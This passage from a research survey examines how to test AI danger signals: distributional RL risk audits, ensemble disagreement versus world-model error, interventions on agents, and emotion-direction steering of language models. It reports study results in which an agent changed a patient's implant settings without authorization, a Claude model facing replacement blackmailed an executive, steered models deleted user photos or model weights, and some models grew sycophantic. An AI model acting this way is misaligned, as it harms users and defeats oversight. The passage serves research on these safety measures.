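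Jiao and Anderson did not test whether their probabilities are calibrated. They trained the single probe with equal total weight on safe and unsafe records, so its scores are probably too high wherever unsafe runs are rare, as with the fear models described earlier. They also leave calibration on unfinished runs to future work. In one of their examples, a patient asked an agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changed them without authorization. The score was already 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had acted. An alarm at that point would also stop agents that were about to refuse.

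## Testing reported uncertainty against repeated rollouts

A return distribution predicts how often each outcome will follow an action, so a single outcome cannot confirm or refute it. Testing it requires many rollouts from the same state. Prasad (2026), in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, ran 9.6 million rollouts, mostly for agents that play small video games. Most of the largest risk differences these agents had learned between actions did not appear in the rollouts.

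### When two actions seem to trade off risk

Suppose an agent has three actions, each with four equally likely returns.

| Action | Returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| B | 0, 4, 6, 10 | 5 |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 10 | 7 |

B has a higher average than A but can return 0, so a cautious agent might prefer A. C is better than A for any agent. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, makes this kind of caution precise:

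$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \le q_\alpha\right]$$

Here Z is the return, α is the share of outcomes that count as the worst, and q_α is the return at the upper edge of that share. With α = 0.25, the CVaR is 4 for A and 0 for B. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore picks A, while one that maximises the average picks B. Stachowicz and Levine preferred CVaR to the single worst outcome, which can be very noisy and may have no lower limit.

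To find states where caution would change the choice, Prasad starts from the *1-Wasserstein distance*, W₁, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two lists of equally likely returns, it is the average absolute difference after sorting both lists and pairing them in order. For A and B the differences are 4, 0, 2 and 6, so the distance is 3. For A and C they are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the distance is again 3, although C involves no trade-off. The *excess Wasserstein gap* subtracts the difference between the two averages, μ₁ and μ₂:

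$$\Delta = W_1(Z_1, Z_2) - |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

The gap is 3 − 1 = 2 for A and B, and 3 − 3 = 0 for A and C. It is always twice the smaller of the two actions' average advantages over each other. A beats B by 4 in a quarter of cases, which averages to 1 over all cases, and B's average advantage over A is 2, so the gap is 2 × 1 = 2.

The gap is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. Every risk measure that prefers higher returns then ranks the two actions the same way. When the gap is positive, each action is better at some quantiles, so a cautious agent and an average-maximising agent may prefer different actions. Prasad treats a positive gap in the learned distributions as a *risk claim* and tests whether real returns show the same gap.

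### How the audit reaches a verdict

Prasad trained 33 agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The agents used three algorithms that represent return distributions differently. QR-DQN learns the return at each of 51 fixed quantiles, C51 learns a probability for each of a fixed set of returns, and IQN learns a function that gives the return at any quantile. The audit has five steps:

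1. Let the trained agent play until it has visited 2,000 different states. Rank them by the learned gap between the two actions with the highest averages. Choose seven states from each of seven bands of the ranking, which gives 49 states per agent.
2. Save copies of the simulator at up to 16 visits to each chosen state. For each of the two actions, run 2,000 restart rollouts that begin with that action and then follow the agent's policy. Calculate the gap between the two sets of returns.
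3. Split the returns of a single action into random halves and calculate the gap between them, many times over. These gaps are pure noise, because both halves come from the same action. They form the *permutation null*, and a trade-off is confirmed if the measured gap clearly exceeds it.
4. *Bootstrap* the measured gap by resampling the returns and recalculating it many times. A claim is refuted if the learned gap is larger than 97.5 percent of the results.
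5. Correct for the number of tests. With 245 states per game, a test at the 5 percent level would confirm about 12 trade-offs even if none were real.

For the last step, Prasad used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the positive results to 10 percent. The procedure sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and counts the first k as positive, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most 0.10 × k/m.

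Confirmation and refutation are separate tests. Confirmation uses only the rollouts, so it shows that a trade-off exists but not that the agent learned its size correctly. A small false claim can be neither confirmed nor refuted, because it is within the noise.

Two moments can look identical to the agent while the simulator's hidden variables differ, and the learned distribution then has to cover several situations at once. The audit therefore uses several copies of each state. To check for this problem, Prasad measured how much the average return varied between copies, and reported the states with little variation separately.

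### Two errors that produced convincing but wrong audits

The first version of the audit saved each state with a standard copying function. That function also copied the simulator's random number generator, so every rollout from a saved state replayed the same future. All the returns were identical, which made all of the learned risk look false. Prasad noticed the error because the results were deterministic in a game where objects appear at random. Giving each restored copy a fresh random seed fixes the error.

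The second version of the audit did not account for the *noise floor* of the distance measure. Two samples from the same distribution almost always cross somewhere by chance, and the excess gap can't be negative, so noise always pushes it above zero. In one Breakout state with widely varying returns, 200 rollouts per action gave an average gap of about 0.07 between samples from the same distribution, and one in twenty gaps exceeded about 0.22. Because it counted any gap above 0.05 as real, the second version confirmed two thirds of the claims, all because of noise. The floor shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so using 2,000 instead of 200 lowers it by a factor of about 3.2. In the final audit, the median threshold for a real trade-off was 0.07.

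The errors made the agents look wrong in the first audit and right in the second. A tester who already expected either result would have had little reason to doubt the audit that produced it.

### What the rollouts showed

The table shows the share of claims that the final audit refuted among the top 2 percent of states, which a person looking for risk would examine first.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
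|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

In the rest of the ranking, the audit refuted 5 to 20 percent. It did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. Hidden variables don't explain the refutations, at least in Breakout, where QR-DQN's refutation rate was still 80 percent among states whose copies gave similar returns.

A large false claim is easier to refute than a small one, so these rates alone don't show that the agents put their claims in the wrong places. Prasad therefore randomly reassigned each QR-DQN agent's learned gaps among its audited states, keeping the large gaps at the top of the ranking, and repeated the analysis. The audit refuted 81 percent of the reassigned top claims and 79 percent of the originals, so the agents' placement was no better than chance. The correlation between learned and measured gaps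 was also close to zero, ranging from −0.11 to 0.08 across algorithms and games.

Poor placement could explain these two results, but so could an absence of real trade-offs in the audited states. In that case, any claimed trade-off would be false, and the learned gaps would have nothing to correlate with. The games therefore provide strong evidence that the agents learned false trade-offs, but they can't show whether the same agents would recognise a real one.

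The clearest false signals came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. In 14 of the 70 top QR-DQN states, the ball was already lost. All 2,000 futures gave identical returns, yet the learned gap was as high as 0.44. Someone relying on that gap would have seen an important choice between a safe action and a gamble, although neither action could affect the return.

Prasad traces the false claims to the training process. All three algorithms learn partly from their own predictions for the next state, which keep changing as the agent learns. In Breakout, the refutation rate was already 81 percent after 500,000 steps and stayed between 81 and 88 percent up to 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The other agents trained on a game typically reproduced about 4 percent of the size of a top claim, whereas gaps that came from the game should appear in the same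 states for separately trained agents.

Clements, Robaglia and colleagues had earlier pointed to this weakness in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The spread of a learned distribution can mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and they proposed a way to separate the two. A learned distribution can also be too narrow. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) compared learned returns with repeated rollouts in a simple chain of states and found that one training objective could make the distribution collapse while its average stayed roughly right. An agent that chooses actions by their average return could therefore perform well even when its learned distribution is badly wrong.

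Evidence from full-size Atari games is more limited. Prasad audited one publicly available QR-DQN agent for each of two games. The audit refuted all 14 top claims in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest, where the learned gaps were about the same size as the noise. Both agents had also trained without the random action repeats that the audit used.

### A test with known answers

An audit may confirm nothing because its method can't detect a real effect. Prasad checked for this with a *positive control*, a test case with a known real effect. In RiskyGrid, the agent walks along a ten-step corridor. At each step it chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a fair coin flip that gives either 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. Both options have the same average reward, so when g is above zero they differ only in how much the reward can vary. The value of g varies from 0 to 2 between steps, and the agent can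 see it.

The audit confirmed 143 of 147 states. In the other four, g was zero, so there was nothing to confirm. It refuted none of the 42 top claims. The learned and measured gaps correlated at 0.92. The agents underestimated the size of the gaps but ranked them well. In a fainter version, with nonzero values of g from 0.05 to 0.4, the audit confirmed 96 to 100 percent of the real trade-offs at every level, and the correlation was 0.89.

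This is good evidence that the method works and that a QR-DQN agent can learn real risk when the risk is visible and simple. But trade-offs are easier to detect in the control than in the games. Nearly every state in RiskyGrid contains one, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts p-values up to almost 0.10, whereas a single real trade-off among 245 states would need a p-value of about 0.0004. The audit could therefore miss an isolated trade-off in a game, but it probably did not miss many, because about as many states passed before the correction as chance would produce. Prasad also acknowledges that he had no test with known answers for faint risks that arise from the workings of a game.

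### Acting on the advice

Learned distributions might still help an agent choose the safer of two actions. Prasad tested this in top-ranked states where the two actions clearly differed in rollout CVaR, the average of the worst 10 percent of outcomes. The table shows how often choosing by learned CVaR and choosing by learned average each led to the safer action.

| Game | QR-DQN: CVaR / average | C51: CVaR / average |
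|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% / 44% | 65% / 71% |
| Seaquest | 34% / 63% | 28% / 56% |
| Asterix | 52% / 48% | 36% / 57% |

IQN's CVaR did well in Breakout (79 percent against 42), was near chance in Seaquest and did worse than its average in Asterix (47 percent against 73). Prasad found no rule for predicting when a user should trust the advice. Each figure in the table comes from only 14 to 35 states, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but QR-DQN's poor result in Seaquest probably isn't. When the test used the worst 25 percent of outcomes instead, the learned CVaR picked the safer action only 24 percent of the time.

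The comparison probably tests the agents' estimated averages as much as their risk estimates. Since the audit confirmed no trade-offs, the safer action in these states probably also had the higher true average. Accurate estimates of the average would then rank it higher almost every time, so 44 percent in Breakout suggests that the learned averages were poor too.

### Three repairs that did not work

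Prasad trained QR-DQN agents to maximise CVaR, so that the shape of the return distribution affected every decision. The audit refuted 88 to 98 percent of the agents' top claims and again confirmed none.

An ensemble of five networks did somewhat better than a single member, reducing the refutation rate from 95 to 81 percent in Breakout, from 100 to 98 in Seaquest and from 95 to 57 in Asterix. It also produced the only confirmed trade-offs in these games, all eight of them in Breakout. The correlation between learned and measured gaps stayed low, at 0.14 or less.

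This result doesn't apply directly to Stachowicz and Levine's rally car, because its ensemble combines the members' predictions differently. Suppose one network predicts a return of 10 with certainty and another predicts 0 with certainty. Prasad averaged the members' quantiles, which here gives a return of 5 with certainty and hides the disagreement. Stachowicz and Levine pooled the members' predictions, which gives an even chance of 0 or 10, so the worst half of outcomes averages 0. They prove that the CVaR of the pooled distribution is never higher than the average of the members' CVaRs, so pooling makes the car more cautious when its networks disagree. They did not check the car's predicted distributions against repeated rollouts.

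The last repair was recalibration, which replaced each learned gap with a value fitted to the measured gaps. In RiskyGrid, the corrected gaps passed the audit and kept at least 98 percent of the real trade-offs. In the games, the only correction that reduced refutations shrank the top claims to between 12 and 22 percent of their original size, and they no longer predicted any trade-off. Prasad concludes that the learned distributions contain no usable information about risk, so rescaling can't help. The near-zero correlations are consistent with this, but the recalibration result adds little evidence, because any good correction would shrink the gaps to near zero in a game without detectable trade-offs.

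### Limits of the audit

Every test measured return, which reflects harm only as far as the reward does. The excess gap also captures only differences between actions. If both actions carry the same chance of a crash and the agent has learned neither risk, the learned gap and the measured gap are both zero, and the agent passes. To detect this failure, a tester would have to count crashes in the rollouts and, for each action separately, compare the learned distribution with that count.

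The method also requires many restarts from the same state. These are cheap in a simulator, where the whole set of audits cost less than nine dollars in computing time, but nobody can put a real car back into the same skid 2,000 times. With 20 repeats, the noise floor would be ten times as high as with 2,000. In the Breakout state described above, gaps of up to about 0.7 could arise by chance, which is more than the largest false claim in a lost game. Prasad suggests that robot testers use their few repeats on states where the model predicts clearly different levels of risk.

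### Does ensemble disagreement track true model error?

Disagreement within an ensemble of world models should be high where the models' predictions are wrong. Testers can measure that error directly by running the same actions from the same state in a simulator. Many systems rely on disagreement to track error, because they train agents inside a world model and reduce the reward wherever the ensemble disagrees.

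In an early comparison, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues found a fairly strong link between an ensemble's disagreement and its true error. They trained ensembles on recorded movements of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and tested them on movements that other policies had produced. Disagreement, measured as the largest difference between any two members' predictions, had a rank correlation with true error of 0.79 for HalfCheetah and 0.77 for Hopper.

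They then built a harder test from policies that had learned to exploit the model, so that it predicted much higher returns than the policies earned. The correlation fell to 0.58 for HalfCheetah but stayed at 0.75 for Hopper. The harder test matters more for safety, because an agent that trains inside a model tends to move towards behaviour whose returns the model overestimates most.

Disagreement among ensemble members can rank prediction errors well but badly understate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a published world model of a four-legged robot with an ensemble of five. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error, and it ranked errors better than the forecast step number alone did.

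If an ensemble's spread matched its errors and the errors were normally distributed, 68 percent of the errors would fall within one standard deviation. The actual share was 16 percent for one-step forecasts and 4.6 percent over 100 steps. To reach 68 percent, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large over 100 steps, so no single correction factor works for both.

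Singh found two likely causes. The five members share most of their network, so they also share its mistakes. After every step, all five continue from the same averaged prediction, which stops their differences from building up. When each member continued from its own predictions instead, the share within one standard deviation over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. A separate correction factor for each forecast length brought that share back to 68 percent but still missed too many large errors, and it worked less reliably on episodes a model had not seen in training. These results come from one robot walking with one gait.

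Disagreement may also stop growing while errors continue to grow. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a type of world model that turns camera images into latent variables and predicts future ones. In four simulated tasks, they had the model predict 50 steps ahead, then carried out the same actions in the simulator. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position accumulated. The researchers suggest that the predictions drift towards familiar situations, where the ensemble agrees even though the robot in the simulator is somewhere else.

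Some of the fall in disagreement would have happened anyway, as with the recovery after the sepsis flags, because the researchers chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement. That selection can't explain the results from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low and flat as the error grew.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports the most direct test of a changed environment. Its world model predicts how a T-shaped block moves when a simulated robot pushes it, and error is the distance between the block's predicted and actual positions. Under normal conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with error one step ahead, but only 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined future. Disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, unlike in the models Berger and colleagues studied, but it no longer ranked the errors well.

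Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulator partway through a run. On a slippery floor, where the block kept sliding after a push, the error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to sound in 5 percent of normal runs sounded in only 2 percent of the slippery-floor runs. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block, raised disagreement to 1.13 times the usual level, more than any physical change did.

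To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's three most recent images with three copies of the latest one, which removed all information about how the block was moving. The error hardly changed, even on the slippery floor. The networks had not learned to use the block's motion, probably because the block in their training data moved only while the robot was touching it. Their predictions for a sliding block were therefore all wrong in the same way and didn't disagree, so adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't help.

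A simpler signal, the difference between the last prediction and what the camera then showed, did double on the slippery floor, but it is available only after the step. The experiment covers one task and one type of model, and its three networks had much less training than the published version. However, the published network did not account for the block's motion either.

Unfamiliar actions can also weaken the link between disagreement and error. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five networks that predict the features of future images. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error when a trained policy chose the actions, but 0.03 when the actions were random. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly for these networks. The same formula did slightly worse than disagreement alone on two other types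 of world model, where correlations fell from 0.78 to 0.76 and from 0.42 to 0.39. A correction that works for one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

Even where disagreement tracks model error, the error may have little to do with danger. In the arena with moving obstacles described earlier, Wang also made the robot's route planner penalize disagreement. Collisions rose from 26 percent of runs without the penalty to 34 percent with a strong one. A difference of that size over 200 runs could be partly chance, but the penalty failed to make the robot safer. With the same world model and planner, a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle reduced collisions to 1 percent.

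## Changing the hazard, and changing the signal

A signal can do well in all the comparisons described so far without responding to danger. If every pit in a robot's training environment looks like a dark patch on the floor, a signal that responds to dark patches will rise before each fall, rank dangerous states above safe ones and, after recalibration, match the observed frequency of falls. The pits and patches always appear together in this environment, so collecting more data from it won't expose the problem, and the tester has to intervene to separate them.

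A tester can intervene in two ways. The first is to change the hazard, keep everything else the same and watch the signal, which shows what the signal responds to. The second is to change the signal inside the network, leave the environment unchanged and watch the agent's behaviour, which shows whether the signal affects what the agent does. A signal can pass either test and fail the other. A car's fuel gauge, for example, responds to the fuel level, but pushing the needle to "empty" doesn't stop the engine.

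### Separating a hazard from its appearance

The tester builds four versions of the same scene to find out whether the robot's signal responds to pits or to dark patches, and records the average signal as the robot approaches in each version. The readings in the table are invented.

| | Dark patch visible | No dark patch visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pit | 0.70 (open pit) | 0.12 (pit under a thin cover that looks like floor) |
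| No pit | 0.66 (patch painted on solid floor) | 0.10 (plain floor) |

The signal responds almost entirely to dark patches. Ordinary episodes can't show this because they contain only open pits and plain floor, so a pit and a visible patch always occur together, and the signal is 0.60 higher when they do. The covered pit and the painted patch separate the two effects. Making a patch visible raises the signal by 0.58 when there is a pit and by 0.56 when there isn't, an average of 0.57. Adding a pit raises it by 0.04 when a patch is visible and by 0.02 when none is, an average of 0.03.

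The network may still be working correctly, because no signal can respond to something the agent has never been able to observe. If the covered pit looks exactly like plain floor, the camera images are the same in both scenes, and so is any signal computed from them. The gap of 0.02 would then come from chance, or from a visible trace of the cover that the tester overlooked. Similarly, a painted patch that looks exactly like a pit ought to produce a high reading in a world where nearly every dark patch is a pit.

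A fairer test gives the robot evidence of what is really there. The tester could roll a ball towards the spot while the robot watches. A signal that tracks the hazard should fall if the ball crosses the painted patch, and rise if the ball drops through the cover. The test only works for an agent with memory, because once the ball is out of view, the current image no longer shows what happened.

The tester's change also has to affect the hazard alone. Moving the robot away from a pit reduces its exposure but also changes its view of the whole room, so either could explain a change in the signal. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from research on causation. Filling in the pit would be more precise.

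### Interventions on game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested *saliency maps*, heatmaps that show how strongly each part of an image affects a network's output. Researchers often used these maps to explain what an agent had learned. Their survey found 46 such explanations in 11 papers, and only three of the explanations were backed by more direct experimental evidence. To check these explanations, Atrey and colleagues changed a game's underlying state and let the game redraw the image, so the agent always saw a scene that could occur in the game.

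One test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Enemies near the player seemed to have higher saliency, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby threats. In a recording of 1,000 frames, the link was weak and inconsistent. One of the five enemies tended to have higher saliency when it was closer (a correlation with distance of −0.28), while another tended to have lower saliency (0.12). When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04. These estimates are too noisy to rule out a slight effect, but the strong effect that the saliency maps had suggested is unlikely.

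In another test, the researchers froze, reset or scrambled the score displayed on the screen. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, yet the saliency of the score changed over time in almost the same way in each case. The maps therefore revealed little about how the agent used the score. Later work such as *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats saliency more systematically, as a measurement of attention patterns. Even with a better measurement, researchers still need an intervention to show what it responds to.

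*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) changed the agent rather than the game. The agent played CoinRun, where it must reach a coin while avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies. The researchers found patterns of activity in one layer of the network that seemed to detect particular objects. They edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws, or to enemies moving left, and counted failures over 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed by hitting each type of object.

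| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it hit them about 34 times as often and had no measurable effect on its other failures. The pattern of activity therefore did help the agent to avoid buzzsaws. (Blinding it to enemies moving left also made it hit more enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction.)

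The run with invisible buzzsaws resembles the covered pit, since the hazard is still there but the agent can't see it. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised failures by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit meant to blind the agent to them raised failures by 12.4 points, so the edit removed only about 39 percent of the agent's ability to avoid them. The researchers concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Similarly, an agent that still avoids a hazard after a tester removes one danger signal may have been using that signal along with others.

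The agent also produced a false danger signal without a painted patch. Its value function, which estimated the chance of completing the level, fell from 94 to 85 percent for a single step, mainly because the network had misidentified the agent's own crouching figure as a buzzsaw.

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) matches single neurons to logical rules about the state of the game, then changes the state to test whether the neurons respond as the rules predict. In Blackjack, one neuron matched the rule that the dealer's card is between 7 and 10, and it switched off when the researchers changed the card from 9 to 5. They call it a "risk-sensing neuron", but the rule doesn't mention the player's hand. Against a dealer's 9, a player with 15 is much more likely to lose than a player with 20. Varying both hands,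 as in the two-by-two design, would show whether the neuron tracks the risk of losing or only the dealer's card.

Jiang and colleagues also changed a player's hand from 20 to 14. A neuron for high hands switched off, and the agent took another card instead of stopping. But changing the hand changes the input to the whole network, so other neurons could have caused the agent to act differently. To find out whether this neuron was the cause, a tester has to change the neuron while keeping the hand the same.

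*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) intervenes inside the network in this way. Its agent plays a box-pushing puzzle, and the researchers trained probes to read the agent's plan from its activations. Adding the probes' directions to the activations made the agent plan and follow an unnecessarily long route far more reliably than adding directions from random probes did. A tester could study a danger signal the same way, by adding the direction for "pit" at a safe square and checking whether the agent walks around that square.

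### Changing only the dose

For a language model, the hazard is often a description in a prompt, so a tester can change it by editing a few characters. Anthropic's Tylenol test, described earlier, varied one number. The researchers computed the "afraid" direction used in that test from 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. They averaged Claude's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token (a token is a word or part of a word), by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged the results for the "afraid" stories and subtracted the mean over all emotions.

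What remained could still reflect features of text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the main patterns that together accounted for half of the variance in emotionally neutral conversations and removed them from every emotion direction.

They took the readings immediately before Claude's reply. As "afraid" rose with the stated dose, activation along "calm" fell, as Anthropic reports.

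In a second prompt, the user says they feel great after taking Tylenol because all the pain has gone, and asks for help getting more. Anthropic compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with one of 8,000. The early layers of the network showed no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" direction was more active for the larger dose. The 8,000-milligram prompt is close to the covered pit in the two-by-two design, because it contains a danger but no frightened language. A panicked message about a harmless dose would correspond to the painted patch, and would show how much the wording alone can raise the signal.

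Both prompts describe a danger to the user, not to Claude. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) asks whether such directions track emotions or the situations that go with them.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, varied who was being harmed. They extracted a "pain" direction from each of 25 open-weight models. It responded to harm aimed at the model in the conversation, but not when the user was suffering. Fear directions showed the opposite pattern, so in these models a tester would learn little from a direction labelled "fear" about whether the agent itself was under threat.

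### Steering Claude's preferences

Anthropic also changed the signal by *steering*, which means adding a direction to a network's activations, or subtracting it, while the network is running. The researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked Claude to choose between every possible pair. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, a type of rating borrowed from chess.

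Before any steering, activation along "blissful" as Claude read about an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's score, and activation along "hostile" had a correlation of −0.74. The researchers then steered half of the activities by adding an emotion direction only at the tokens that described them. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose that activity 77 percent of the time after the "blissful" change and 15 percent of the time after the "hostile" one.

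Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the original link between the emotion and Claude's preferences. The directions that correlated with a preference could therefore also produce it. But these are stated preferences about hypothetical activities, so they don't show how the model would act when faced with a hazard.

In a separate experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model used blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction raised that rate, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it. A later section covers similar steering experiments on reward hacking.

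### Replications on open models

The overall arrangement of the emotion directions is easy to reproduce. In Claude, the main axis of variation among them correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of *valence*, or how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The axis appeared in the second half of Apertus's layers, but in Gemma it was strongest in earlier layers and then faded. A tester who used the same layer for both models could therefore miss the signal in one of them.

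*Arousal*, the intensity of an emotion, was less reliable. Its correlation with the second axis reached 0.45 when van der Ben and colleagues used stories written by Gemma, but no more than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. The difference appeared in both models, so it probably comes from the stories. Fear is a high-arousal emotion, so a weak arousal axis should particularly concern anyone using these directions to look for danger.

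In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) used Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant and found a valence correlation of 0.72. Hollowell also ran 47,274 ordinary documents through the model to see where each direction was most active. For 52.6 percent of the directions, the peak was on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". But the passages around these peaks usually fit the emotion, so an average over a passage is safer than a single high reading.

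Hollowell listed the 20 highest-scoring passages for each of 16 fear-related emotion directions. The 320 entries included only 72 different peaks. At these extremes, the directions all acted as a single detector of racing hearts. Racing hearts often accompany danger in stories, but they also occur in people who are exercising or in love, so this is another case of the dark-patch problem.

Neither of these studies tried steering, and the replications that did had mixed results. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the dose and preference tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In prompts that differed only by a number, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction, and "afraid" again rose with the Tylenol dose. The emotion readings also predicted the model's preferences. But steering had almost no effect, and the small effect it had was in the wrong direction. Steering toward "content"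 lowered scores by 4.6 points, steering toward "hostile" raised them by 0.7, and only 3 of 35 emotions moved preferences in the expected direction.

Hong argues that this is a real difference between the models. On this account, positive emotions make Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average falls, and Llama's scores also cover a narrower range than Claude's. The range is about 3.6 times narrower, which would shrink Claude's gain of 212 points to about 59 but can't explain a loss of 4.6. The difference could also arise because Hong steered one layer and Anthropic steered several. Hong acknowledges that this could affect the size of the result, so the cause remains uncertain.

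The replication *Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B. The model blackmailed in 86 percent of runs without steering, 89 percent with "desperate" added, 82 percent with "calm" added and 91 percent with "calm" subtracted. The rates are in the expected order, but with only 100 runs per condition, even the largest gap, between 82 and 91 percent, could easily be due to chance. *The Geometry of Yes* found that steering towards positive emotions made Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B more sycophantic. Steering with emotion directions can therefore work in open models, but a tester can't assume that it will have the same effect as in Claude.

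### How hard to push

Successful steering shows that changing the activations along a direction can change behaviour, but not that the signal affects behaviour at the levels it reaches by itself. Suppose the robot's danger signal normally lies between 0.10 and 0.70, and the robot brakes only when the signal exceeds 3. A tester who adds 5 will make the robot brake every time, even though the signal has never done so by itself. A very large push can also create activations unlike any in training, and the network's response to those may be arbitrary.

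The preference experiment added a vector half as long as a typical activation. In the plots that Hong compares, Anthropic's "blissful" readings for the 64 activities ran from about −0.02 to 0.04. If these are cosine similarities, like the readings in Anthropic's other plots, the natural signal varied by about 6 percent of the activation's length, and the added vector was roughly eight times as long as that range. The experiment shows that the direction can change preferences, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary variation in the signal does.

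In the blackmail experiment, pushes were at most a tenth of the typical activation length, which is closer to the natural range, but some results were still irregular. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Subtracting a large amount of "calm" often had the same result. A tester who tried only one strength would have missed this change in behaviour. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, so reducing a signal that resembles fear can make an agent more dangerous.

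Steering can also produce behaviour that is rare without it. Tagliabue and colleagues gave models buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Qwen 2.5 models steered or fine-tuned towards "pain" pressed the harmful button in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent for unsteered models. They did so even when they got nothing in return.

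Two checks indicate that the "pain" direction has a specific effect and doesn't simply break the network. Steering with random directions of the same length, or with a fear direction, led to far fewer harmful choices than steering with the "pain" direction. Steering also left the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on factual questions unchanged, at about 69 percent. The researchers interpret the effect more as a disruption of harm avoidance than as an attempt to escape pain. But because harmful choices are so rare without steering, these results provide little evidence about what a naturally high "pain" reading would lead to.

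*Activation patching* keeps the signal within its normal range by copying a reading from one natural situation into another. In the robot example, the tester would replace the 0.10 signal at plain floor with the 0.70 from the open pit, then do the reverse at the pit. If the robot slows down on plain floor and fails to slow down at the pit, the signal affects its behaviour at the levels it normally reaches. If only a much larger value slows it down, the natural signal probably has little influence. The tester should run the pit test only in a simulator.

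A signal that clearly affects behaviour may still not help an agent recognise danger. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) took a model that judges from photographs whether buildings are unsafe after earthquakes, and steered it with a fear direction derived from emotional scenes that contained no structural damage. Without steering, the model identified 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms among the other 28 buildings. With the fear direction added, it identified 28 of the 37. Neither a random direction of the same length nor a happiness direction had a significant effect.

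The fear direction mainly changed the model's *decision criterion*, or how much evidence it needs before it calls a building unsafe. The model became much quicker to raise an alarm, so it caught many more of the unsafe buildings, but it became slightly worse at telling them apart from the others. Zhou measured this discrimination with a score that takes false alarms into account, which fell from 1.52 to 1.03. By Zhou's formulas, the lower score corresponds to 10 false alarms among the 28 other buildings.

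## When the setting or the use of the signal changes

The tests described so far check a danger signal for one policy, in one environment and for one use. A change in any of these can make the signal misleading, even if the network stays the same. The agent may start visiting states it used to avoid, or meet a hazard that its sensors can't detect. People may also begin to act on the signal, which changes the outcomes they would use to check it.

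### Habits that hide a hazard

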